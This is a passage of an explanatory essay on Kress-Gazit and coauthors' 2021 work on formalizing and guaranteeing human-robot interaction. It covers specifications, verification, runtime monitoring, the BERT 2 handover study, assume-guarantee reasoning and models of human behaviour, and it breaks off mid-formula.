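# Hadas Kress-Gazit and coauthors on formalizing and guaranteeing human-robot interaction

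## The 2021 article and what it means by a guarantee

Human-robot interaction (HRI) is the study and design of robots that act with or around people. It includes robot arms that share a workbench with a factory worker, robotic wheelchairs, exoskeletons, self-driving cars and airport kiosks that give directions in conversation. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do, and for checking or proving that it does so or building one that does. Engineers have long applied them to automation such as aircraft controls, but seldom to the part of a robot's work that involves a person.

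In *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021) argue that before robots that interact with people can leave the laboratory, the field needs explicit definitions of good interaction, explicit assumptions about people, and algorithms that check robots against both or build robots that satisfy both. The seven-page article surveys the available techniques and sets out eleven research questions. It reports no experiment and proposes no single model of a person.

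The article grew out of Seminar 19081, held from 17 to 22 February 2019 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center that hosts research seminars in computer science. The organizers were Rachid Alami of the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol, and Guy Hoffman and Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell University. They wanted to bring together experts in computational human-robot interaction, autonomous systems, formal methods, and cognitive and social psychology. The seminar's page, Dagstuhl's *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), lists 36 participants, including all fifteen coauthors of the article and a few people from companies (Honda, ABB, Google). Kress-Gazit and colleagues circulated a preprint in 2020, and *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society of computer scientists, published the article in September 2021.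 The preprint's title had an asterisk after the word "Guaranteeing". An asterisk like this usually means that conditions apply, and a good part of the text is about those conditions.

The organizers criticized both of the main groups they invited. HRI researchers had built computational models of people, but without verification in mind, and they rarely specified correct behavior formally. Formal methods researchers had concentrated on the robot and its surroundings, and had paid little attention to what makes people different from the rest of the environment. Unlike a gust of wind or a moving cart, a person working with a robot has intentions and beliefs, and acts on them in ways that coordinate with what the robot does. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey, finds that many approaches still treat people as sources of uncertainty or change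 in the surroundings, though others now model them as adversaries or collaborators.

### Specifications, safety and liveness

A specification states precisely, usually in a formal language, what a system should and should not do. Most specifications combine safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In an example from Kress-Gazit and colleagues, the safety property is that an aircraft's control system is never in take-off mode and landing mode at the same time, and the liveness property is that the aircraft eventually reaches cruising altitude.

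Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, makes such sentences exact enough for a computer to check. With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the two aircraft requirements become:

- G ¬(take-off ∧ landing)
- F (cruising altitude)

A robot needs to satisfy both safety and liveness properties, because one that never moves satisfies "never strike anyone" but is useless. A safety violation happens at a definite moment, so a recording can capture it. A finite recording can never show that a liveness property without a deadline has failed, because the required event might still happen. Engineers therefore often add a time limit so that a test can detect a failure.

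### Four techniques, from most to least exhaustive

Kress-Gazit and colleagues sort the available techniques by how much of a system's possible behavior each one covers. Covering more behavior takes more computation and requires a cruder model of the world.

The first approach is synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller or plan from a specification. An engineer supplies the specification and a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings, including people. The algorithm returns a controller, such as a state machine that determines the robot's next action in every situation the model contains. The controller is called "correct by construction" because the way it is built ensures that it meets the specification within the model. Synthesis requires the coarsest abstraction of the four approaches. It cannot show that the specification captured what people wanted, or that a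 real workshop behaves like the model.

Formal verification checks a design that already exists. Given a model of the design and a specification, it produces either a proof that every possible behavior of the model meets the specification or a counterexample, a particular run that violates it. The proof does not cover anything the modeler left out. A counterexample is often more useful than a proof because it gives the designer something concrete to repair. Model checkers explore the model's states exhaustively, while theorem provers reason from axioms. Probabilistic versions return the probability that the requirement holds.

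Runtime monitoring checks the robot's behavior while it is operating. A monitor compares the robot's sensor readings and events with the specification as they occur and raises an alarm when they depart from it, so that the robot can stop or switch to a safe mode. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on requirements for robots that help people dress, describes earlier work that used monitoring to adjust a dressing robot's behavior during the task. Monitoring takes little work because it leaves the design alone. But a monitor covers only the run in progress, and an alarm raised at the moment of contact comes too late to prevent it.

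Testing is the least exhaustive of the methods and the most realistic. Testers supply the robot or a simulator running its actual software, a set of scenarios, and a rule for telling a pass from a failure. They get back pass-or-fail verdicts and a measure of how much of the system the scenarios exercised. Testing yields no formal guarantee, because a system that passes every test could still fail in a scenario that nobody tried.

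### One handover, checked three ways

The authors hold that no single technique is enough, and they cite a robotics experiment that Eder coauthored. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016; journal version 2020), Webster, Western and colleagues applied three techniques to one small task and compared the answers.

The robot was BERT 2, a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and the manufacturing task was to assemble a table with a person. The person signals the robot to begin. BERT 2 picks up an object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, looks at the object and pulls gently. The robot then checks whether the person's head points toward the object, whether its own fingers register a pull, and whether the person's hand is on the object. If all three conditions are met within a time limit, it lets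 go. Otherwise it keeps its grip.

The team's success requirement was that 95% of handovers succeed in a hypothetical factory, or 60% for a research prototype. Seven other requirements, drawn largely from industrial safety standards, covered behavior such as hand speed near a person and not releasing the object to someone who wasn't ready.

The team first modeled the interaction in about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They had no measurements yet, so they guessed that each sensor would be right 95% of the time. They also assumed the person would always look, pull and reach correctly and never lose interest. PRISM calculated a success probability above 99.999%. The probability was this high because the modeled robot could keep rereading its sensors for up to 100 seconds.

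In a physics simulator running its real control code, the robot succeeded in 80 of 100 trials. The object sometimes slipped from its hand, which the formal model did not account for. When the team had the physical robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, it dropped the object three times, compared with about twenty in the simulator and none in the formal model.

Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Of the twelve failures, seven came from pressure sensing that missed a gentle pull, three from motion tracking that lost the object, and two from the robot's grip. The team used these measurements to correct both models.

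| Stage | Handover success |
|---|---|
| Model checking, guessed sensor accuracy | above 99.999% |
| Simulation, first version | 80 of 100 |
| Volunteers with the real robot | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation after tuning | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Model checking, measured sensor accuracy | above 99.999% |
| … with one sensor reading per handover | 90.0% |
| … with grip failures added | 88.2% |
| … with a rare software fault added | 88.0% |

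The robot met the 60% requirement and missed the 95% one. The final agreement to within a fifth of a percentage point is less impressive than it looks, because the team had fitted both models to the volunteers' results. This included lowering the simulator's minimum pulling force by trial and error until the failure rate was about right. Webster and colleagues concede that the match somewhat overstates the simulator's accuracy. A hundred trials also leave room for error, since a conventional 95% interval around 88% runs from about 80% to 93%.

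The earlier disagreements between the techniques are better evidence for combining them. PRISM's first result was correct for the model but wrong for the robot, and only comparing the techniques revealed this. Putting measured sensor accuracies into the same model changed almost nothing, which exposed a deeper mistake. The model applied rates measured over whole handovers to each of many sensor readings. In one of 500 simulated runs, the control code crashed because it could not reach the motion planner in time, a fault the volunteers never encountered.

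Other requirements fell between the techniques. The formal model contained no speeds or distances, so PRISM could not address the three requirements about closing the hand near a person, starting slowly and moving slowly at close range. Experiments did address the slow start, and the robot broke that rule in 20 of 98 tests by the results table. (The running text gives 78, which is the table's number of passes.)

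The requirement not to release the object to an unready person had the weakest evidence, although it passed. PRISM gave it a probability of 1, but in a model where the person always behaves correctly and the team had set the rate of false "ready" signals to zero. No volunteer was ever unready, so the experiments could not test it. The simulator recorded 53 passes, which matches the number of runs in which a sensor wrongly classed a cooperative simulated person as unready, so the simulations did not include an unready person either.

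### If the person behaves as assumed

That gap is a small example of why Kress-Gazit and colleagues call it "unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system". Physical systems are uncertain, people have their own characteristics and habits, and the two affect each other. People also differ from one another and change as they get used to a robot. BERT 2's formal model covered only the small part of human behavior that a handover needs, and Webster and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that such a model would ever cover all human behavior.

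Kress-Gazit and her coauthors still want guarantees, because even a partial one offers benefits that testing cannot. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including those no tester would think of. It also narrows the search for the cause when something goes wrong, and its list of assumptions shows whoever deploys the robot where it should not be used. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, similarly uses formal reasoning to establish properties within a model and measurement to examine how well the model fits the world.

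The technique that makes partial guarantees respectable is assume-guarantee reasoning. It shows that a system behaves correctly provided that its inputs satisfy a stated assumption. In HRI the person supplies the input, so the guarantee takes this form:

*If the assumption about the person holds, the robot meets its specification.*

Logically, this guarantee is an implication, A → φ, where A is the assumption and φ is the specification. An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so if the person violates A, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees φ. A synthesis algorithm given only this implication could even satisfy it by making A false, for example with a controller that blocks the person from doing what the assumption requires. Designers have to exclude such solutions separately.

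An invented example shows the arithmetic. A robot moves at up to 0.25 meters per second and comes to rest within 0.5 seconds of the command to brake. It brakes as soon as a person is 0.95 meters away. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving, and the assumption is that people move at no more than 1.6 meters per second. In the worst case the two head straight for each other, and the robot keeps its full speed until the last instant. The gap they close is then the stopping time multiplied by the sum of the speeds:

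0.5 × (1.6 + 0.25) = 0.925 meters

The robot brakes at 0.95 meters, so it stops with 2.5 centimeters to spare, which rules out contact while it is moving. If someone approaches at 2.0 meters per second, the robot needs a gap of 0.5 × (2.0 + 0.25) = 1.125 meters, which is more than 0.95, so the guarantee no longer holds. A gap of 0.95 meters is enough only for speeds up to 1.65 meters per second, slightly above the assumed limit.

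A collision may still be avoided after the guarantee lapses, because the person may stop or turn aside, or the robot may brake faster than its worst case. Contact is also possible while the guarantee holds, since someone who keeps walking will run into a robot that has already stopped, a case the specification did not cover. The example also assumes that the sensors detect the person at exactly 0.95 meters, without delay or error.

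Industrial practice already relies on an assumption of this kind. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, includes a mode in which the robot must keep a protective distance from them. This is the shortest permissible distance between a person and "any moving hazardous part of the robot system", as quoted in *Safe physical HRI* (2019). The calculation adds up how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot travels in that time, and allowances for sensing errors. If the person's speed isn't measured, the calculation assumes 1.6 meters per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). That survey calculates the distance for a commercial arm, the UR10e, assuming that it reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. Even with the arm moving at 5 meters per second, the distance is 0.236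 meters before adding allowances for errors in locating the person.

An obvious objection is that this sort of guarantee is only as good as its assumption, and people are the part of the system that engineers can least hold to an assumption. A proof about people who walk at 1.6 meters per second does not help someone who is struck while running for a phone. It may even do harm if people on the factory floor hear the word "guaranteed" without the condition.

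Assuming less about people is a poor solution. To allow for someone sprinting at 8 meters per second, the hypothetical robot would have to brake whenever anyone came within 4.125 meters, which would make it useless at a shared workbench. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), a paper on planning for robots that work with people, describes the same problem in general terms. Requiring a robot's strategy to succeed against every possible human strategy restricts the robot too much, while prescribing what the person does restricts the person.

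Kress-Gazit and colleagues accept that guarantees depend on assumptions about people and make this part of their case. Every robot that works near people relies on such assumptions, whether or not anybody has written them down. Writing them down shows the limits of the guarantee and helps designers build systems that "degrade gracefully when assumptions are violated". Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin add in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) that guarantees should not be trusted if their assumptions fail, and a system can act on that only if someone has stated the assumptions in a form the system can check.

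The reply is convincing for the invented robot, because a camera can measure walking speed. If a monitor detects a person approaching at 2.0 meters per second from far enough away, it can trigger braking at 1.125 meters instead of 0.95, and the guarantee holds again under a wider assumption. If the warning comes late, the robot can still brake at once, and in the worst case contact would come after about 0.42 seconds, during the last tenth of a second of braking. The reply is weaker when the assumption concerns something no sensor measures directly. BERT 2 had to infer readiness from a head angle, a slight movement of its fingers and the position of a hand, and it inferred wrongly in ten of the 98 handovers in which it kept its grip on the object.

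## Specifying what counts as good interaction

The invented robot arm had one requirement, never to touch anyone while moving. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give three cases in which avoiding collisions is not enough. A self-driving car merging onto a highway is safest if it waits until no other vehicle is near, which could take hours on a busy road. Requiring that the car eventually merge doesn't help much, because a car that waits for hours still meets that requirement. A rehabilitation robot has to keep a patient upright while staying out of the way, since patients benefit less from therapy if they let the robot do the work. An airport kiosk that gives directions is unlikely to hit anyone, but it fails if it interrupts travelers or gives them false or irrelevant information.

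The article's first three research questions concern what a specification should be able to describe, how it can express trust, and what should count as a failure.

### States beyond position

A specification can refer only to what the underlying model represents. Positions and speeds are enough for "never exceed the speed limit" or "keep a safe distance". They can't capture over-assistance, because a patient standing straight has the same position and speed whether their own legs or the robot's motors are holding them up. The kiosk's model needs to include who is speaking, and perhaps what the traveler already knows. Each addition can make verification harder, because an algorithm may have to consider every combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and twenty in more than a million.

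An invented example shows what one extra quantity can do. Suppose a robot supports a patient who is practicing standing, and its sensors measure the patient's tilt in degrees and the robot's help as a torque in newton meters (N·m). Signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to temporal logic, can express two requirements:

- G (tilt < 15)
- G (tilt ≤ 10 → help ≤ 5)

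The first keeps the patient from falling. The second limits the robot's help while the patient is nearly upright. A short run might look like this:

| Moment | Tilt | Help | Tilt below 15°? | Help rule satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4° | 0 N·m | yes | yes |
| 2 | 8° | 6 N·m | yes | no |
| 3 | 12° | 14 N·m | yes | yes, the limit does not apply |

The run satisfies the first requirement by a margin of 3 degrees, and the patient is safe throughout. It violates the second at moment 2, when the robot applies 1 N·m too much torque, helping when it should have held back.

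The formulas don't cover whether the patient felt helped, was frightened or made any effort. They set no limit on help above 10 degrees, so a robot could comply by letting the patient lean to 11 degrees and then hauling them upright. They also ignore the direction of movement, although a patient at 8 degrees and falling fast may need those 6 N·m. A designer could add a formula for each of these if a sensor measured the relevant quantity, but no sensor measures whether a patient felt helped.

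### Norms and handovers, as of 2019

Two papers that the article cites show how far researchers had got with richer states. In *Authoring and Verifying Human-Robot Interactions* (2018), Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues presented RoVer, a program for designing a robot's conversations out of blocks such as greeting, asking and handing something over. Each block is a small state machine covering both the robot's actions and the person's. The model can therefore track who is speaking, where the robot is looking and whether the person is ready, busy or unavailable. The team wrote social norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events. The rule against interrupting, for instance, is:

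G (human speaking → ¬ robot speaking)

A model checker tests the design against these norms and reports violations in plain English. Even the simple norm F (farewell) needs an assumption about people, because the robot can never say goodbye if the person keeps it waiting forever.

Nine students with some programming experience tried RoVer by designing an information robot for the entrance to a university building. The five who received the checker's feedback judged the number of errors in their designs more accurately than the other four, and rated errors as easier to find and understand. They were no faster, they did not find errors significantly easier to fix, and their final designs were not significantly better. With nine people, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The checker also raised false alarms because it treated unlikely events the same as likely ones. In a 2019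 extended abstract, *Computational tools for human-robot interaction design*, the same group proposed software that would also repair or build the interaction.

RoVer's users could not write their own norms, which matters because a norm that suits one setting may not suit another. Porfirio and colleagues cite a study of a hospital delivery robot whose attempts to get attention seemed friendly to staff on one unit but disruptive on another, where people were harder to interrupt.

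Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers* (2019), chose STL because handovers depend on distance and timing. Their model includes the positions of the robot's gripper, the person's hand and the object, and whether the robot, the person, both or neither has hold of it. One requirement sets a time limit for reaching the handover point:

G (signal → F[0, t₁] gripper at handover point)

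F[0, t₁] means "at some time within the next t₁ seconds". A synthesis algorithm repeatedly predicts the motion of the person's hand and computes the robot's next movement. If no movement can satisfy the specification, the robot stops.

The team tested this requirement in simulation, using recordings of people handing objects to each other. With the gripper limited to 1 meter per second, the algorithm could meet a one-second limit for 14.3% of the recorded motions, a two-second limit for 91.4% and a three-second limit for all of them. At half that speed, it could meet the two-second limit for only 2.9%. These percentages fit a sample of 35 or 70 motions, not the 72 that the paper describes. A factory could use such figures to estimate how much longer handovers would take under a lower speed limit. But the people in the recordings were adjusting to another person, and nobody did a handover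 with the robot. The timing guarantee applies only "as long as the human behavior allows for it".

### Trust in both directions

Kress-Gazit and colleagues argue that people will trust a robot to act safely only if it visibly does so, which may require a considerable safety margin. The invented robot arm could satisfy its specification by stopping 2.5 centimeters from a person, but few people would be comfortable standing that close to it. To stop half a meter away, it would have to start braking 1.425 meters from the person instead of 0.95.

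The formula for such a rule uses a distance to represent trust, and someone has to find out which distance works. Silano, Afifi and colleagues (2026), in *STL-Based Motion Planning and Uncertainty-Aware Risk Analysis for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe how van Waveren and colleagues adjusted a drone's minimum distance and maximum deceleration to each person's ratings of how safe it felt. Silano and colleagues take this as evidence that physical safety does not imply perceived safety. Their own STL specification, for a drone that hands tools to power line workers, includes comfort and visibility and forbids the drone from approaching from behind. They tested it only in simulation, so it is still unknown whether workers would feel safe.

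When a person and a robot share control, the robot also has to "trust" the person, meaning rely on them to do their part. The 2021 article links this to deciding when the robot should step in, which depends on the person's ability and fatigue. The 10-degree threshold in the standing example already reflects such a judgment, because the robot relies on the patient to recover from smaller tilts with little help. The same run would break the rule twice if a therapist raised the threshold to 12 degrees for a stronger patient, and not at all if the therapist lowered it to 6 degrees for a weaker one.

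A fixed threshold is a poor model of trust because trust should change as evidence about the person comes in. Kress-Gazit and her coauthors think trust goes beyond typical safety and liveness specifications and needs formal languages that can capture it, but they don't propose one.

### Which failures are worse

Social failures differ in how much they matter. A robot that comes too close to someone may annoy them briefly, while one that drops an object they are carrying together could affect how the person works with it from then on. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest measuring such failures or arranging them in a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Designers could then agree that dropping the object is worse than interrupting, without deciding whether interrupting is worse than standing too close. A robot that can't satisfy every requirement could use the ranking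 to choose the least harmful violation.

A pass-or-fail check doesn't rank violations by severity. RoVer's evaluation counted errors without regard to severity, which its designers list as a limitation. STL can measure the size of a violation, but that doesn't determine whether 1 N·m of excess help is worse than 1 degree of excess tilt.

*SMT-Based Control and Feedback for Social Navigation* (Campos, Pacheck and colleagues, 2019) includes a rough ranking in its controller for a robot that walks beside a person. The robot has five requirements: don't get too close to the person, don't fall too far away, keep clear of walls, stay within speed limits, and roughly match the person's speed and direction. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which finds values that satisfy a mix of logical conditions and inequalities, chooses each movement in about 0.02 seconds.

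If the solver can't satisfy all five requirements, it searches for a movement that violates only one, and the robot's response depends on which. If the robot would come too close to the person or a wall, it stops. If it would end up too far from the person, it keeps following and issues a warning. If it would violate the speed or direction requirement, it issues a warning and, unless it would hit something, carries on as before. If at least two requirements must fail, the robot stops and waits.

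This ranks the robot's responses more than the failures, because nothing in the formula makes the solver give up the less serious requirement first. The evaluation was also generous, because the researchers programmed the simulated walker to obey the robot's feedback. In simulation, an inattentive walker cornered the robot, which then got stuck. When the robot could give feedback such as "you are too close", the pair recovered and reached their destination. A real person might not hear the message, or might find it rude.

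### Writing requirements for a dressing robot

*Plenty to FRET About* describes how researchers at the University of Manchester turned 146 requirements in ordinary English into formal ones for robot-assisted dressing, in which a robot helps a person get an arm into a garment. The paper does not cite the 2021 article and is not a response to it, but it gives fuller evidence about what it takes to specify good interaction and what a specification should contain.

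The requirements came from an analysis of what the person or the robot might do wrong at each stage of dressing. The researchers rewrote them in FRETISH, the restricted English of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). A FRETISH sentence has fixed places for the triggering condition, the responsible component, the timing and the response, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. The rule that the robot should stop when it loses track of the person becomes "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the dressing robot to clarify requirements.

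The 146 requirements became 117 unique formal ones. Some split into several, such as one rule about people who get in the robot's path, which contained three duties: pausing and reminding the person to keep still, alerting someone who moves out of range, and making an emergency stop. Others merged because different hazards required the same response. In 82 of the 117, the robot had either to respond immediately or to do one thing before another.

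The researchers had to replace vague words with numbers. Corrective action "in a timely manner" became action within 30 seconds, while "timely" in another requirement became five time steps. Detecting potential collisions with "a high level of accuracy" became detecting them with a probability of at least 0.9. The researchers took such figures from the dressing expert's experience in laboratory experiments. People can challenge these figures in ways they couldn't challenge "timely" or "high". A probability of 0.9 allows the robot to miss one potential collision in ten, and 30 seconds is a long time to wait with an arm stuck in a sleeve. FRET can expose a vague word, as the researchers point out, but it can't supply the right number.

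Software can also check formal requirements to see whether any robot could satisfy all of them together. This check found that one rule conflicted with two others. The first required the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there was ambiguity or risk. The other two, for incomplete speech and loud background noise, required it to use more than one means of communication before confirming. The robot can't do both when it gets an ambiguous command in a noisy room. The researchers proposed rewriting the first rule, but did not report whether the new version removed the conflict.

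The check also found failures at the first moment in four of the six categories of requirements. The researchers attribute these to missing assumptions about the state in which dressing begins. The results are incomplete because the checker crashed or ran out of time on some groups of requirements and did not account for probabilities.

One requirement was that the robot should listen for the person's speech while giving audio feedback. Another was that it should stop the feedback when the person speaks. These mean different things, but both became the same formula, under which the robot stops its audio when it detects speech. A robot with its microphone off never detects speech, so it satisfies the formula while ignoring a person who is telling it to stop. The mistake is easy to miss because the formula is valid and looks reasonable. Finding it requires someone who still has the original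 sentences and knows why they were included.

This is a single case study, and its source material is mostly about hazards. Analyzing what might go wrong is a good way to find missing warnings and emergency stops, but it is less likely to find a requirement that the person should enjoy being able to do part of the dressing themselves.

### Tools for people who do not write logic

Few therapists or factory workers will learn temporal logic, and Kshirsagar and colleagues acknowledged that STL is difficult for untrained users. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes two alternatives to writing formulas by hand. People can state requirements in structured English, in a graphical editor, or in ordinary language that a language model translates. Software can also infer a formula from examples of good behavior, and sometimes of bad behavior.

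Language models make specifications easier to write, but they can also introduce mistakes. If a model mistranslates an instruction, a later proof will cover the wrong requirement. LIMP, a system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses language models to turn an instruction into a temporal-logic task, then lets people inspect the robot's interpretation for such mistakes.

In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask users to separate hard rules from soft preferences. The system is for general planning, such as work schedules, not specifically for robots. A language model translates the hard rules into a form that a model checker can verify, and a language model also judges whether the plan respects the preferences. Earlier research had found that hard rules alone were too rigid and that numerical weights confused people. In studies with general users and experts, the two labels improved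 perceived usefulness, performance and satisfaction without making the system harder to use. The labels rank failures at two levels, which people evidently find manageable. For a social robot, though, many norms would probably count as soft, and the system relies on a language model's judgment rather than proof to check those.

Such tools are hard to compare. In *Guidelines for a Human-Robot Interaction Specification Language*, Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2023) found little standardization in how researchers design and validate them.

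People often specify too much when they instruct a robot, and *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) presents a web tool to address this. A nurse might tell a robot to collect medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the hallway, it will still go to the room first. The tool removes steps that later steps already imply, then asks users whether they care about each remaining action or only its result, and whether the order matters. Li and Porfirio first tried language models for removing steps, but found them unreliable and used a conventional algorithm instead.

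The researchers recruited 61 people online and gave about half of them two fixed goals, that a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. The tool cut the instructions by about half, and users restored very little. Of the 28 sets of instructions they analyzed for the fixed goals, 21 achieved both goals after the tool shortened them. Users could then review and change the shortened instructions, but the number stayed at 21, so seven people finished their review with at least one goal still unmet.

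## Modeling people who adapt and differ

Kress-Gazit and colleagues want a richer model of people than the formal model used for BERT 2, in which the person always looked, pulled and reached correctly. They write that "a human is not another dynamic physical element in the environment", because people have beliefs, goals, social norms, desires and preferences. They don't say how to model any of these, but they give a short list of requirements for a model and eight research questions: one on stating assumptions about behavior, three on adaptation and four on differences between people.

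People's beliefs alone make them difficult to model. A worker who steps out for a minute may come back with an outdated idea of what the robot has done. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner for such absences that estimates the person's beliefs separately from the robot's along each possible course of action. The planner uses the difference to choose when the robot should communicate.

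Kress-Gazit and her coauthors ask for assumptions about people that support verification, are computationally tractable and capture what is distinctive about humans. These requirements are hard to meet together. A walking-speed limit of 1.6 meters per second is a single inequality that an algorithm can handle easily, but it leaves out whether the person has seen the robot. A designer could add that fact, along with whether the person is in a hurry or expects the robot to stop, but each addition doubles the number of situations the algorithm may have to check. A psychologist's written description might capture the person better still, but no algorithm could check a robot against it.

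### Five ways to represent a person

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs describe the main options in their survey, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, and each option supports a different kind of guarantee.

| The person as | What a designer can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A disturbance | The requirement holds for any motion within a stated limit, or with a stated probability if the motion is random | The model leaves out intentions |
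| A worst-case adversary | The requirement holds whatever the person does within the model's rules | The robot is overcautious, or no strategy exists |
| A collaborator | The requirement holds if the person does their part | The guarantee lapses when they don't |
| An agent with uncertain behavior | The requirement holds with a calculated probability | Someone has to estimate the probabilities |
| No model, only live feedback | The robot responds correctly to a given signal | Nobody knows in advance how the interaction will end |

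In an invented example, a robot has to clear parts off a bench it shares with a worker. Carrying everything itself uses 10 units of battery. Offering to split the load uses 4 units if the worker helps and 12 if the worker ignores the offer.

A robot that treats the worker as an adversary compares the worst cases, 10 and 12, and works alone, so it never learns that the worker was willing. *Efficient Symbolic Approaches for Quantitative Reactive Synthesis with Finite Tasks* (2023) formalizes this worst-case goal as completing the task with the smallest possible budget under all possible human strategies.

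*Let's Collaborate* (2022) still guarantees that the robot finishes within its resources, but chooses its actions by minimizing regret, which is how much more of those resources the robot uses than it would have used had it known the person's reaction in advance. Working alone could lead to a regret of 6, if the worker would have helped, while making the offer could lead to a regret of 2. The robot therefore makes the offer if its battery has 12 units, enough to finish after a refusal, but would have to work alone with 11.

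A designer who assumes the worker will collaborate may give the robot a battery of only 4 units, which strands it if the worker is busy. If the worker instead helps with probability p, the offer uses 12 − 8p units on average, which is less than 10 whenever p is above one quarter. But if the worker never helps, the offer always uses 12. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024) also objects to the usual probabilistic model, the Markov decision process, because it assumes that the person acts with fixed probabilities. The paper instead proposes a game that includes chance and also lets the person choose strategically.

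Choosing a limit for disturbances is difficult. If an engineer overestimates the disturbance, there may be no workable plan, and if they underestimate it, the result may be catastrophic. For an underwater vehicle in a current, Tumova and colleagues describe a method that computes the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still meet its specification. The operators then decide whether to launch. The same approach suits the invented robot arm, which can handle people moving at up to 1.65 meters per second. A factory manager can judge whether anyone there moves faster.

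### A delivery robot and a worker's backlog

Real systems often mix these representations. In *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions* (2019), Schlossman, Kim and colleagues synthesized a controller for a Toyota robot that brings work to a person and takes finished work to an inventory station. They model the person as a backlog of work between 0 and 100%, which stands in for stress because too little work can bore people and too much can frustrate them. The backlog falls by about 3.3 percentage points every ten seconds while the person works, and each delivery adds 50 points, or about two and a half minutes of work.

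The specification has three parts:

- G (backlog > 0)
- G (backlog ≤ 87%)
- G F (robot at inventory station with finished work)

G F means "again and again, forever". A synthesis tool called Slugs treated the problem as a game between the robot and its surroundings, which control obstacles, failed drop-offs and, within limits, how fast the backlog shrinks. Slugs found a winning strategy for the robot in under five seconds when the backlog started between 30% and 86.7%. Outside that range, no strategy could meet the specification.

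The researchers made the opponent less hostile by adding assumptions about people. They assumed that nobody deliberately steps into the space the robot is heading for, that anyone in its way moves by the next time step after the robot asks, and that the worker never takes a break or stalls for long.

The team ran the robot for 30 minutes with people getting in its way, and also started runs from each end of the permitted range. The backlog peaked at 86.7% and stayed within its limits. During the 30-minute run, the worker walked off for three minutes. The synthesis had not covered this, but the researchers had separately programmed the robot to wait and to stop updating the planner until the worker returned. In another run, the robot needlessly drove one position forward and straight back, because nothing in the specification discouraged wasted movement.

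These runs are good evidence that the robot can carry out the strategy, but weak evidence about workers. The backlog seems to have been calculated by the model rather than counted from unfinished items on the desk, and nobody measured stress. Schlossman and colleagues call the model a "toy model". It does answer the article's question about stating assumptions on behavior, and it is small enough to solve in seconds. It does not represent adaptation, since the worker's range of speeds is the same after eight hours as after one. It also has only one kind of worker, although the researchers point out that a designer could substitute another model.

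### When people change

People become less careful with machines as they get used to them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of operators who cut corners and leave less room around obstacles. Their first question about adaptation is which mathematical structures can describe a model whose rules change over time. The changes happen on several time scales at once. A person tires between morning and evening, and a patient's abilities improve or decline over months.

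They then ask how a robot can detect such changes while it is operating. Someone may steer a robotic wheelchair less because they trust it more, because they are tired, or because their hands are getting weaker. A monitor can easily detect the drop in steering, but the right response depends on the cause, since a tired user may need more help and a trusting one may need nothing. The survey by Tumova and colleagues describes a similar dilemma for changing surroundings in general. Planning for every change in advance can be very inefficient, but if the robot waits and reacts, there may be no provably correct response.

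The question about feedback loops is the hardest of the three, because the robot helps cause the change. Suppose a new employee approaches the invented arm cautiously, at 1.2 meters per second. After three months of seeing it stop every time, she walks past at 1.7. The arm now needs 0.975 meters to stop but has only 0.95. She sped up because the arm was reliable, and her new pace violates the assumption its reliability depended on. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest that driving cultures may arise in a similar way, as drivers adapt to one another until each place has its own conventions. They want researchers to verify the safety of the behavior that emerges in the long run as well as that of the first encounter.

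Several papers from 2025 and 2026 approach this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. Suppose an engineer measures how far each of 99 pedestrians strayed from their predicted path and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. The next pedestrian will then stay within that margin with a probability of at least 90%, however inaccurate the predictor is. This guarantee requires all 100 pedestrians to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference.

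A robot can break that condition by changing its own plan. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that people move differently in response to the new plan, so a margin calculated from old recordings loses its guarantee. Methods that update the margin during operation need a long warm-up. The paper's own method simulates how people would respond to each plan and recalculates the margin, so it matters how realistic the simulated people are.

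Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, change the plan in rounds and limit how much each round can change. Let r be the current margin and q the margin that the latest recordings support. A number κ bounds how strongly a change in the margin affects people's motion by way of the robot's plan. The next margin r′ has to satisfy:

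r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

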